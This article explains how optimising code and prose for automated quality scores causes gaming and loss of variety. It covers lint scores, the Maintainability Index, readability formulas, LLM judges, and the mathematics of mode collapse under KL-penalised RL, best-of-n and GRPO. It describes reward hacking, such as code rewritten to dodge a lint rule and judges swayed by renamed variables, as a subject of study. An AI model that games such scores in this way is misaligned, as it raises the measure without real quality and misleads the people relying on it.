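# How optimising for automated quality scores narrows the variety of code and text

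## Background: how a quality score becomes a target

An automated quality score is a number that a program computes to estimate the quality of a piece of code or text. It may be a maintainability metric, a count of warnings from a static analyser (a tool that inspects code without running it) or a grade from a judge (a language model that marks outputs, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric). Software teams have long used such scores to check finished work. Developers of AI systems now also use them to produce the work, by training on, searching for or selecting whatever scores highest. The score may then rise without any improvement in quality, or the system may produce fewer and fewer kinds of output, even though each one is good.

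### One function, three solutions

A small Python function is enough to show both problems. It reports whether every number in a list is even. A programmer can write it with a loop, by recursion (the function calls itself on a shorter list) or with a call to the standard library:

```python
def all_even(numbers):              # loop
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 != 0:
            return False
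    return True

def all_even(numbers):              # recursion
    if not numbers:
        return True
    return numbers[0] % 2 == 0 and all_even(numbers[1:])

def all_even(numbers):              # library call
    return all(n % 2 == 0 for n in numbers)
```

The loop, the recursion and the library call give the same answers on lists of ordinary length, but static analysers treat them differently. In Pylint, a widely used Python analyser, the rule *consider-using-any-or-all / C0501* flags a loop of this kind and gives the library call as the correct form. The matching rule in Astral's analyser Ruff, *reimplemented-builtin (SIM110)*, recommends a built-in function as more concise and readable. Suppose a score starts at 10 and loses one point for each warning and each `if` or `for` statement. The loop would score 7, the recursion 9 and the library call 10.

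That number is the proxy, the quantity a system optimises. The target is the quality it stands for, here how easily another programmer can read and change the function. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the target as r*(x, y), the true but unobserved worth of output y for prompt x, and the proxy as r̃(x, y). They call the proxy misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the order in which r* ranks outputs. A score that is always two points too high is harmless by this test because the order stays the same. The harm comes when a worse program scores above a better one, because an optimiser will then favour the worse program.

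Misspecification is hard to avoid in software because a program can pass its tests and still be slow, insecure or unreadable. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* that such competing criteria are hard to reduce to a single number. Most of the systems they survey optimise only part of what a developer wants.

### Four ways a score enters production

Quality scores can first take effect when developers choose training data. Developers score a large collection of files, discard the low scorers and train a model on the rest. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) dropped every Python file that scored below 7.0 on Pylint's ten-point scale, with an extra penalty for overly long comments. This reduced the collection from 36.7 million files to 24.1 million. The criteria can include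 style as well as correctness. *Seed-Coder* (2025), for example, lists consistent naming and common formatting among the marks of high-quality code.

A developer can also rewrite low-scoring examples instead of discarding them. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) used a language model to score code files from 0 to 10 and then rewrite files from the middle of the range. The rewritten files scored about 8 whatever their original score. The same model did the scoring and the rewriting, so the results are weak evidence that the code improved, but they clearly show the scores converging.

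Best-of-n selects among a model's outputs without changing the model. Researchers call the model in this setting the policy, meaning a probability distribution π over possible outputs for each prompt x. The system draws n outputs y₁, …, yₙ from π and returns the one with the highest score r(x, yᵢ). If the policy writes the library call 30% of the time, best-of-8 under the illustrative score returns it about 94% of the time. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) counts simplicity among the method's advantages, since it needs no extra training, but warns that it can worsen the exploitation of a flawed score. Rejection sampling can make the effect of selection permanent, because developers keep only the top-scoring outputs and fine-tune the same model on them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes rejection sampling as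 among the most widely used and least documented methods of its kind.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes the tests. Like best-of-n, it uses several samples, but it measures the model instead of choosing an output. Suppose one model passes each of ten tasks on half of its independent attempts, while another always passes five of the tasks and always fails the other five. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at k = 10 the first reaches 99.9% and the second is still at 50%. Such a gap can reveal lost variety, but only variety that affects the test results. The three versions of `all_even` all pass, so a model that writes all three gets the same pass@k as a model that writes only one.

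Reinforcement learning from a score changes the policy itself. The model produces outputs, a scorer rates them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. In the standard form that Wang and colleagues give, training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the first term is the average score and the second is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting distribution π_ref. The coefficient β sets the price. The scorer may be a model that researchers have trained on human preferences, a judge, or something that runs the code, such as a test suite. Masud and colleagues recommend tests as the main reward wherever tests exist, with softer qualities as a supplement. One system they describe, Posterior-GRPO, adds a preference score only after the program has passed, so that a pleasing answer cannot make up for a wrong one.

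Repeated mutation and selection can change the programs while the model stays fixed. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) defines an evolutionary coding agent by four parts: a task with an evaluator that can run code, an archive of candidate programs, one or more language models that edit or combine them, and a procedure that selects which programs feed the next generation. In a typical loop, such as the one in *EvoMaestro* (2026), selection favours high scorers, a language model modifies them, the evaluator scores the results, and these go back into the archive as possible parents. Any preference in the score therefore influences selection again in every generation. Designers of these systems try to protect variety, for instance by keeping separate subpopulations. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) adds a novelty check. If a new program is too similar to one in the archive (a cosine similarity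 above 0.95, for example), a language model assesses whether the difference is meaningful.

### Gaming, narrowing and Goodhart's law

Gaming means raising the proxy without raising the target. In reinforcement learning the usual name is reward hacking, and some definitions are stricter: Wang and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which the proxy goes up and true quality goes down. The illustrative score is easy to game. This version of the function contains no `for`, no `if` and nothing for the loop rule to flag, so it gets the full 10 points:

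```python
def all_even(numbers):
    i = 0
    while i < len(numbers) and numbers[i] % 2 == 0:
        i += 1
    return i == len(numbers)
```

It is correct, and most readers would find it harder to follow than the plain loop that scores 7.

Narrowing is a fall in the variety of acceptable solutions that a system produces. Suppose a model starts out writing 50 loops, 20 recursions and 30 library calls in every 100 attempts at a problem, with an average score of 8.3. After training, it writes 100 library calls and averages 10. If the library call really is easier to read, readability has improved along with the score, but the model has still stopped producing two of the three solutions.

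Gaming can also occur without narrowing. The `while` version is only one of many awkward ways to avoid the penalised statements, and a model that used a dozen of them would produce more varied but worse code than before. The two failures occur together when a model finds one trick and uses it every time. Because either failure can occur without the other, a test for one can miss the other. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, relays a case from Pandey (2026) in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of its output fell 6.5-fold. Anyone who tracked only accuracy would have missed the fall. The account is second-hand and concerns a deployed system, and it does not suggest that a quality score caused the fall.

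The general principle behind gaming is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about targets for the money supply, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it as a means of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, following an earlier formulation by Hoskin, wrote the familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper on audit in British universities. Hood and Piotrowska note in *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* that Goodhart himself did not use the word "gaming". They also retell the classic example, a perhaps apocryphal Soviet cartoon of a nail factory that met its production target, set in tons, by making one enormous nail.

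*Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of rational agents, describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, taken from Manheim and Garrabrant (2018). Regressional Goodhart requires only that the measure correlate imperfectly with the goal. A team that drafts basketball players on height alone will get tall players, some of whom play badly. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the measure outside the range in which the correlation held, often with little warning. Wang and colleagues describe the same thing in language models, where high scores go with real quality early in training but stop doing so once the model being trained produces kinds of output that were rare in the scorer's training data. Causal Goodhart arises when the measure accompanies quality without producing it, as when someone adds comments to bad code because good code tends to have them. In adversarial Goodhart,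 an agent with its own goals deliberately exploits the measure.

All of this concerns how well a score measures the goal. Narrowing is a separate problem, because a score can remain an excellent measure of each program while the programs become less varied.

### Three populations whose variety can shrink

A claim that variety has been lost must specify which set of outputs it covers. The smallest such set is one model's responses to one prompt. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and sampled 50 responses per request from each model, using settings meant to encourage variation. They represented each response's meaning as a vector and compared the vectors in pairs. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 responses exceeded 0.8, whereas responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

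A wider population is the output of different models, which can be varied even when each model's own output is not. If one company's model always wrote the loop and another's always wrote the recursion, the two together would still offer a choice. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between the outputs of pairs of models, and in one instance two models from the Qwen family returned an identical motto for a self-help page.

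Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much these figures establish. Responses to the same request share a topic and a format, so some similarity is expected from any model. Even among pairs of same-prompt responses that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. The original same-prompt pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so a real excess remained, but there was no human comparison group to show how alike people's answers would have been. Schaeffer and colleagues do not deny that concentration occurs, and 80.5% of the 750 metaphors for time in their own sample compared it to a river. The evidence therefore seems to establish some repetition, but not how it compares with repetition in human writing. Neither study isolates the effect of optimising for a score, so neither shows whether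 such optimisation causes the repetition.

The largest population is the work of everyone who uses these systems. Schaeffer and colleagues cite five studies from 2024 and 2025, including Doshi and Hauser (2024), which argue that convergence among models is a real concern for collective human expression. The variety of this work also depends on the users. A thousand programmers who accept the first answer from a model that writes only library calls will end up with a thousand library calls. If half of them rewrite the answer to suit their own projects, much of the variety comes back, but no measurement of the model would show it.

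### When uniformity is wanted

Software teams often want less variety. Shared conventions for naming and layout make code easier to read, because a reader who knows them can concentrate on what the program does. Uniform code can also be better for training language models. After filtering their files, Fujii and colleagues had a language model rewrite them to follow ten criteria from Google's Python style guide. Models trained on the rewritten code gained 7 to 9 points on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with tests, whereas filtering with Pylint had added a little over 1 point. The rewriting model was much larger than the model being trained and may have passed on more than style, so the gain may not come entirely from uniformity, but uniformity did not prevent it.

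Narrowing is a loss only where the lost variety was useful. Most of the useful variety is probably approach diversity (algorithm, design, idea) rather than surface diversity (wording, naming, layout), though the two are not always easy to separate. The loop and the library call check the numbers in the same order and stop at the first odd one, so the choice between them looks like a matter of taste. Astral had even claimed in its documentation that built-ins were more efficient. Ruff's *SIM110*, a later change to the tool, withdrew the claim after a benchmark found that `any()`, the counterpart of `all()`, ran at about a third of the speed of the loop it replaces. The test list held a single item, so the timings mostly reflect the fixed time needed to start the call and are weak evidence about long lists. Still, the loop that the rule flags may be better for a function that runs millions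 of times on short lists.

The recursive version has a different use. A team that only handles flat lists of numbers loses nothing when its tools stop writing it. But if the lists may contain other lists, the recursive version is the only one of the three that already calls itself, which is the step needed to handle them.

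## How maintainability and text quality are reduced to a number

The illustrative score for `all_even` took off a point for each warning and each `if` or `for`. The scores developers use for code have similar inputs (branches, symbols, lines and warnings), and many of the formulas are decades old. Scores for prose come from either word and syllable counts or a judge.

### Branches and symbols

Thomas McCabe proposed cyclomatic complexity in 1976, and Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications*, describe it as still the most widely used measure of code complexity. It is the number of linearly independent paths through a function. A tool draws the function as a graph, with blocks of code as nodes and possible jumps between them as edges, and computes

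G = edges − nodes + 2.

In ordinary code, G equals the number of decisions plus one. The loop version of `all_even` contains a `for` and an `if`, so G = 3. The awkward `while` version also gets 3 from tools that count `and` as a decision. Nesting doesn't affect G, so three `if` statements give G = 4 whether they are in a row or inside one another.

In 2017, SonarSource, the company behind the analyser SonarQube, introduced Cognitive Complexity, a score that adds weight for nesting and for breaks in the code's linear flow. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of code quality, cites a meta-analysis of about 24,000 ratings of 427 code snippets. In that analysis, Cognitive Complexity correlated with how long people took to understand the code and how hard they said it was, but the results for whether they understood it correctly were mixed.

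Maurice Halstead's volume, from 1977, measures the amount of code by its symbols. If a program contains N operators and operands in total, n of them distinct, then

V = N log₂ n.

The line `x = x + 1` has two operators and three operands, making five symbols, four of them distinct, so its Halstead volume is V = 5 × log₂ 4 = 10. Renaming a variable consistently doesn't change V, so `total_price` counts the same as `q7`. *Back to the Future* (2026) lists more basic objections to Halstead's family of metrics: they rest on disputed assumptions, some of their apparent relationships follow from their own definitions, and empirical support is inconsistent.

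### The Maintainability Index

In 1992 Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister combined these counts into one figure, the Maintainability Index. Van Deursen (2014), in *Think Twice Before Using the “Maintainability Index”*, recounts how they did it. Engineers rated a number of Hewlett-Packard systems, written in C and Pascal, from 1 to 100 for maintainability. Oman and Hagemeister computed 40 metrics for the same systems and used regression to find the combination that best matched the ratings. In the version most tools use, the index is

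MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln LOC,

where LOC is the number of lines of code. The original also had a term for the percentage of comments, which later work dropped because, according to *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* (2026), comments proved hard to measure accurately. A percentage could not have told a helpful comment from a useless one anyway.

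A function with V = 1000, G = 10 and 50 lines has an index of 171 − 35.9 − 2.3 − 63.4, or about 69. If a programmer or a model splits it into five functions of 12 lines, each with V = 200 and a G of 2 or 3, each scores about 103, and so does their average. The code has grown from 50 lines to 60, and a reader has to follow calls among five functions. The split may well help if each function does a separate job, but it probably hurts if the cuts were arbitrary. The index rises by the same 33 points in both cases, so the rise is no evidence that the code has become easier to change.

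About 23 of the 33 points come from the line count, 8 from the volume and fewer than 2 from the branches. Because the index uses logarithms, halving the length and volume of every function adds (5.2 + 16.2) × ln 2, or nearly 15 points, whatever their original size. The formula has no term for the number of functions, so an optimiser can gain those points again with each further halving.

The meaning of the gain also depends on the cut-offs. In 1994 Oman and his colleagues suggested 85 and 65 as a rule of thumb, and on those cut-offs splitting the function moves it from the middle band to the top one. Microsoft's Visual Studio multiplies the index by 100/171 and rates any score of 20 or more as highly maintainable. The original function scores 41 on that scale and the split version 60, so both get the top rating. Van Deursen could find no justification for Microsoft's thresholds.

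He also objects to the averaging. A file with one very bad function and twenty trivial ones gets a good average, so *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (2026) reports the highest cyclomatic complexity in a program as well as the average. Despite such objections, the index remains in use for code that language models write. *PreMaQ* (2026), for example, measures maintainability with the index and a 0-to-10 score for code smells, patterns that often accompany poor design.

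### From warnings to a score

Someone has to decide how to turn an analyser's list of findings into a number. By default, Pylint adds up its messages, counting each error five times, divides the total by the number of statements, multiplies by ten and subtracts the result from ten. SonarQube estimates how long each finding would take to repair and divides the total by the estimated time needed to write the file, calculated at 0.06 days per line. It grades this ratio from A (up to 5%) to E (above 50%).

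Dividing by length makes the scores of very short files unreliable. In *Ghost Echoes Revealed*, Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill (2024) describe a five-line Java class in which SonarQube found three smells, including an empty constructor. SonarQube estimated that repairs would take 35 minutes, which gave the file a ratio of 23% and a grade of D. The human experts who had rated the file considered it maintainable.

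Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, built a score that does not divide by length, for use as a reward in training. Their library runs Pylint alongside Radon (complexity), Vulture (unused code), Bandit (security), Mypy (types) and several checks of their own. Each finding gets a weight according to its severity: 0.5 for information, 1 for low, 2.5 for medium, 5 for high and 10 for critical. With W as the sum of these weights, the score is

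r = 1/(1 + W).

| Low-severity findings | Score r | Lost with the latest finding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | – |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.009 |

The first low-severity finding halves the score, while the tenth lowers it by less than 0.01. This offsets much of the effect of the weights. Suppose a program has ten low-severity findings and one critical one, so that W = 20 and r = 0.048. Repairing the critical flaw raises r to 0.091, a gain of 0.043. Removing the only low-severity finding from an otherwise clean program raises r by 0.5, more than eleven times as much. Optimising for r therefore pushes most strongly towards code with no findings at all.

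Because W is a simple total, a short program also has fewer chances to lose points than a long one, which is the opposite of SonarQube's bias. Anything the analysers have no rule for does not affect r. For example, Pylint reports a missing docstring (the description at the start of a function) but does not check whether a docstring is true.

### Readability formulas

Formulas for prose go back further than those for code. Rudolf Flesch published his in 1948, and Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025), in *Readability Reconsidered*, collect it with its main successors:

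| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Flesch Reading Ease | 206.835 − 1.015 (words/sentences) − 84.6 (syllables/words) |
| Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level | 0.39 (words/sentences) + 11.8 (syllables/words) − 15.59 |
| Gunning Fog | 0.4 [words/sentences + 100 (complex words/words)] |
| SMOG | 1.043 √(30 × polysyllables/sentences) + 3.1291 |
| Automated Readability Index | 4.71 (characters/words) + 0.5 (words/sentences) − 21.43 |
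| Coleman–Liau | 0.0588 (letters per 100 words) − 0.296 (sentences per 100 words) − 15.8 |

A higher Flesch Reading Ease score means an easier text, while the other scores estimate the years of schooling a reader needs. Polysyllables are words of three or more syllables. Gunning's complex words are polysyllables too, but exclude some, such as proper nouns. The Dale–Chall formula counts words missing from a list of about 3,000 that most American fourth-graders know, instead of counting syllables.

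None of these formulas accounts for word order, logic or truth. "The cat sat on the mat" has a Reading Ease of 116, and the same six words in reverse order get the same score. Shorter sentences raise the score, just as shorter code raises the Maintainability Index. Splitting a 24-word sentence into two 12-word sentences adds about 12 points, even if the split removes the "because" that linked the two halves.

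Belem and colleagues compared such scores with human judgements of readability in five English datasets. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Ignoring the sign, tau for Reading Ease ranged from 0.32 to 0.58. On average across the datasets, a count of difficult words ranked above every formula.

The researchers also examined the reasons raters had given for 90 judgements. Raters cited wording most often, which the formulas partly capture. But they also cited things that syllable counts don't measure, such as analogies when they called a text elementary and the level at which schools teach the topic when they called it advanced.

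### Judges and rubrics

A judge can take such things into account because it receives the whole text. In the simplest arrangement it gives one overall mark: a prompt that Belem and colleagues tested asks for a single number from 1 to 100 and names sentence structure, vocabulary and overall clarity as factors to consider. With a longer rubric, the judge usually marks each criterion separately and a program combines the marks. If cᵢ is the mark for criterion i and wᵢ its weight, the score is

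s = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Whoever writes the rubric chooses the criteria and weights. The formula doesn't show how the judge applies terms such as "clear" or "well structured", which depends on the judge's training.

Language-model judges agreed with human ratings better than any formula did. With three readability levels to choose from and no examples, Llama 3.3 70B reached correlations of 0.49 to 0.73 with those ratings on the five datasets. But its scores can be coarse. On one set of school science texts, 81% of its scores on the 100-point scale fell on three values, and an optimiser cannot use the scores to choose between texts that tie.

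The evidence for using language models to judge code is weaker. Kadam cites a test on the CoReEval benchmark in which language models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. An older statistical model based on features of the code did better on Java, at 0.31. In another study that Kadam reviews, every judge's scores changed after superficial edits such as renamed variables or added comments. Some renaming does make code more readable, but the finding shows how easily presentation can change a score, and training a model against a judge rewards such edits when they raise the score.

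### How well code metrics predict maintenance

The most direct test of a maintainability score is to have people maintain the code. In *Questioning software maintenance metrics*, Sjøberg, Anda and Mockus (2012) used records of six hired developers carrying out three maintenance tasks on four systems that did the same job but differed in design. They compared the developers' effort with the Maintainability Index, several structural measures, two code smells and plain size. The metrics were inconsistent with one another, and only size and low cohesion (parts of a class that have little to do with each other) were strongly associated with more effort. Sjøberg, Anda and Mockus also warned that repairing the worst spots in a program can cause more trouble for the system as a whole. With only four systems, the study cannot show that the other metrics are useless everywhere, but it used records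 of actual effort on equivalent programs, which most later work lacks.

Borg and colleagues used expert opinion instead. At least three professionals had rated each of 304 Java files, and the researchers measured how well various scores separated the files that most experts found maintainable from the rest. They used the AUC, which is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen maintainable file above a randomly chosen one from the rest, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Maintainability Index reached 0.89, SonarQube's ratio 0.60 and a simple line count 0.95, compared with 0.83 for the average individual expert. The index includes the line count, so its other inputs and the way it combines them seem to have made it worse on these files.

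The main difficulty in validating code metrics is that almost any count will correlate with effort, because longer code has more branches, symbols and warnings and also takes longer to change. The usual remedy is a partial correlation, which measures how well a metric predicts effort among pieces of code of similar length. Xu and colleagues calculated partial correlations for 118 components of applications built around language models, measuring maintenance by the record of changes and bug fixes. Eight of the eleven traditional metrics lost statistical significance. Cyclomatic complexity fell to a correlation of 0.06, and Halstead volume kept only a weak association. The best traditional metric, the number of distinct methods a class can reach, had a correlation of 0.30. These figures may be lower than for ordinary software, because the applications keep much of their logic in prompts, which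 code metrics don't measure. But Xu and colleagues also summarise earlier studies of ordinary object-oriented programs, which found the same loss for several metrics after allowing for size.

A metric can also fail to measure the property it is named after. In *Assessing the Construct Validity of Object-Oriented, Class-Level Code Quality Metrics*, Arif, Kuutila and Ralph (2026) tested 63 metrics for Java classes using factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together. A metric that measures cohesion, for example, should move with other cohesion metrics. They analysed one large project and checked the result on 22 others. Only 24 metrics clearly measured their intended property, and ten grouped with the wrong one. One well-known cohesion metric behaved like a measure of size. Results also depended on the tool. Three programs computed the depth of a class's inheritance, and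 the values from one correlated with those from the other two at only 0.27 and 0.33. Two teams using different tools can therefore optimise the same metric and reward different code.

Code from language models can score well on structural metrics and still have security problems. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares 787,562 human-written functions with versions that models wrote from the same descriptions. The models' functions had about half the lines, half the branching and a third to a half of the Halstead volume. Under the Maintainability Index formula, ratios like these add at least 15 points. Yet in Python and Java, the models' code had more security findings than the human code, and more severe ones. In C, the human code had more of the severe memory-safety problems. The models' functions may be shorter partly because they lack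 error handling, and leaving it out makes a function score as simpler on every structural metric.

Code with a high Maintainability Index can still lose correctness when requirements change, as happened to code written by systems of several cooperating models in *MaintainCoder*, a study Kadam cites. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes measuring maintenance more directly, by the time developers need to modify code after a failure or the effort reviewers spend on it, but does not test the proposal.

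### The case for using them anyway

Defenders of these scores point out that the alternatives are slow and inconsistent. An analyser returns the same result every time, and Robeyns and Aitchison's library checks a program in well under a second. The experts whose ratings Borg and colleagues used disagreed substantially on 17% of the files. Welker wrote in *The Software Maintainability Index Revisited* (2001) that, after nearly a decade of industrial use, the index still gave valuable insight into maintenance problems. Van Deursen advises against the index and recommends that developers look at line counts, which are just as easy to compute.

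Some scores do correlate with outcomes that matter. Code Health, CodeScene's commercial score, combines some 25 code smells into a mark from 1 to 10. In the comparison by Borg and colleagues, it scored 0.95, the same as the line count. They also cite their own earlier research on commercial software, in which files with the lowest marks had 15 times as many defects as healthy ones and took 124% longer to change. Tornhill founded CodeScene and Borg leads its research, so independent confirmation would be welcome. File size could also explain part of both differences, since long files tend to contain more smells and more defects. But Code Health is more practical than a line count because it identifies smells that a developer could fix.

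Security analysers find real flaws too, but miss many. In studies that Kadam collects, the analyser CodeQL detected 27 of 120 confirmed vulnerabilities in Java programs. A single analyser for C and C++ gave a warning on 52% of the commits that had contributed to real vulnerabilities, but at least 76% of its warnings were irrelevant. Such a check is still worth running because it takes almost no effort, provided that a person reviews the findings and no one takes a clean report as proof of safety.

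This defence is strongest when the score is used to flag problems in code that people wrote for other reasons. A limit of 275 lines identified the maintainable files among 304 Java files with 91% accuracy, but nobody had written those files to keep the line count low. A system rewarded for staying under the limit could pass by splitting a 1,000-line file into four without changing any statements.

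## Why maximising a score concentrates output on few styles

Common optimisers can make one style account for nearly all of the output when it scores only slightly higher than the others. This can happen even if the score measures quality accurately and the styles differ little in quality.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Written out for a single prompt, the objective with a KL penalty is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))],

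where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π, and the KL term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the optimum. For any two outputs a and b, Z cancels:

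π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) build their analysis on this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Mode collapse means that a model's output shrinks to one or a few kinds. Training multiplies the starting odds by a factor that grows exponentially with the gap in score. The table shows the result for two styles that score 0.90 and 0.80.

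| β | Factor applied to the odds | Final share of the better style, from 50% | Final share of the better style, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | 23.2% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 88.1% | 45.1% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 99.3% | 94.3% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | over 99.99% | 99.96% |

Most of the variety disappears for very little gain in score. When the two styles start out equally likely, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.02 raises the average score from 0.873 to 0.899, while the weaker style falls from 27% of the output to 0.7%. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a score gap of 0.1 makes the better style more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. With no penalty, any gap is enough to concentrate the output on the better style. In the forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Turner and Einhorn give an example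 with two words whose rewards are 1 and 0.5, in which standard updates keep raising the probability of the first word towards 1.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because π* gives some probability to everything the starting model could write. The proof is sound, but it only guarantees a probability above zero, and a style that turns up once in 10⁴³ attempts will never appear in practice.

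Only the ratio r/β matters, so the scale of the score matters as much as β. Marking programs out of 10 instead of 1, with β unchanged, has the same effect as dividing β by ten. The shape of the score can also have this effect. Robeyns and Aitchison's formula deducts half a point for the first low-severity finding, which at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds in favour of a clean program by 148.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have concentrated on one form of the penalty and overlooked others that might protect variety. The usual form, reverse KL, averages over what the trained model writes. Forward KL averages over what the starting model wrote, so it heavily penalises dropping any of it. GX-Chen and colleagues think the form matters less than the size of β and the gaps between scores. They show that the optimum under forward KL is βπ_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant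 that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the two equally likely styles, this gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 71% at β = 0.1, 91% at β = 0.02 and 99.5% at β = 0.001. The form of the penalty therefore matters at intermediate values of β, but neither form keeps a useful balance when β is very small.

### Best-of-n and repeated selection

Best-of-n has no β, and it ignores the size of the lead. If a style has probability p and always scores highest, the system returns it whenever at least one of the n samples is in that style, which happens with probability

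1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 20% of a model's programs are in the highest-scoring style (p = 0.2) and all programs in a given style get the same score, picking the best of n programs returns that style 59% of the time at n = 4, 83% at n = 8 and 97% at n = 16. These percentages are the same whether the style leads by 0.2 or by 0.0001. In practice, scores vary within a style, so a slightly better style will sometimes lose to a good example of another, which weakens the concentration.

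Rejection sampling repeats the selection. Suppose a developer runs best-of-4, fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring outputs and then runs best-of-4 again. If the fine-tuned model reproduces the mix of styles in its training data, the favoured style rises from 20% to 59% of outputs after one round and to 97% after two, the same share that a single round of best-of-16 would produce. When styles tie and the system picks at random among the top scorers, their odds stay the same on average.

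### Standardised scores in GRPO

Many developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of outputs for each prompt and compares them with one another. As *DGRO* (2025) explains, GRPO uses the normalised scores within a group as advantages. An advantage is the number that determines how strongly training raises or lowers an output's probability:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

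Consider four groups of four programs each, where a program that fails its tests scores 0.

| Scores in the group | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 1.00 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.82 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0, 0.80, 0.80, 0.82 | −1.73, +0.56, +0.56, +0.62 |

A program that scores 0.02 above three other correct programs gets the same advantage, 1.73, as one that scores 0.2 above them or one that is the only working program in its group. The figure is 1.5 in software that computes the standard deviation of the scores with n − 1 in the denominator. In the first two cases, the other three programs are also correct, but they get a negative advantage, so training makes them less likely.

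In the last group, which includes a failure, the lead of 0.02 raises the advantage by only 0.06. In the group where every sample works, the same lead raises it by 2.31, about forty times as much. Correctness therefore supplies most of the training signal while the model still makes mistakes, but once every sample for a prompt is correct, the signal comes entirely from small differences in style. A plain pass/fail score would give every sample in such a group an advantage of zero, so the scores would have no further effect on that prompt.

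Standardising also makes β hard to choose. At β = 0.1, a fixed lead of 0.02 multiplies the odds by 1.2, which barely changes the mix of styles. If the standardised gap of 2.31 were a fixed reward, it would multiply the odds by about ten billion. The reward actually varies because the scores change from group to group, but a β that seems cautious on the original scale may restrain very little after standardisation. Standardising also enlarges a lead of 0.02 in the same way whether it reflects a real difference or random variation in a judge's marks.

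### Collapse among equally good solutions

When two styles have the same score, the exponential factor in the KL formula is 1, so the odds between them stay the same at any β. A model that starts out writing 49 loops for every recursion will still do so at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of the objective, because they call a policy "multimodal" only if every high-scoring output has a high probability. But training has not narrowed the variety of output here, because the rare style is as common as it was before.

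Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, analyses pass/fail scores. Suppose 40% of a model's attempts are correct loops, 10% are correct recursions and 50% fail. As the penalty weight β approaches zero, the optimum approaches 80% loops and 20% recursions, which is the starting model with the failures removed. Without the penalty, a model that writes only loops has the same average score as one that keeps the 80:20 mix, so the objective favours neither. Dymetman notes that some recent work recommends dropping the penalty.

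In experiments, output seems to narrow more than this theory predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. In all but one of the ordinary runs, across a range of β, the model ended up giving only one answer. Most runs settled on 1, which the model had favoured before training. If that preference was already extreme, its persistence could explain those runs, but not the few that settled on 2. Something in the training process must have changed the relative odds of two equally rewarded answers.

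One candidate is the objective itself. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximising the average reward leads to collapse even among equally good outcomes. They analyse a simple learner that has one adjustable number for each possible outcome and turns these numbers into probabilities. If pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and aᵢ its reward minus the current average, exact gradient ascent gives

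d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

Two correct styles earn the same score, but the learner tries the more common one more often. It therefore reinforces that style more often, and the style's lead grows.

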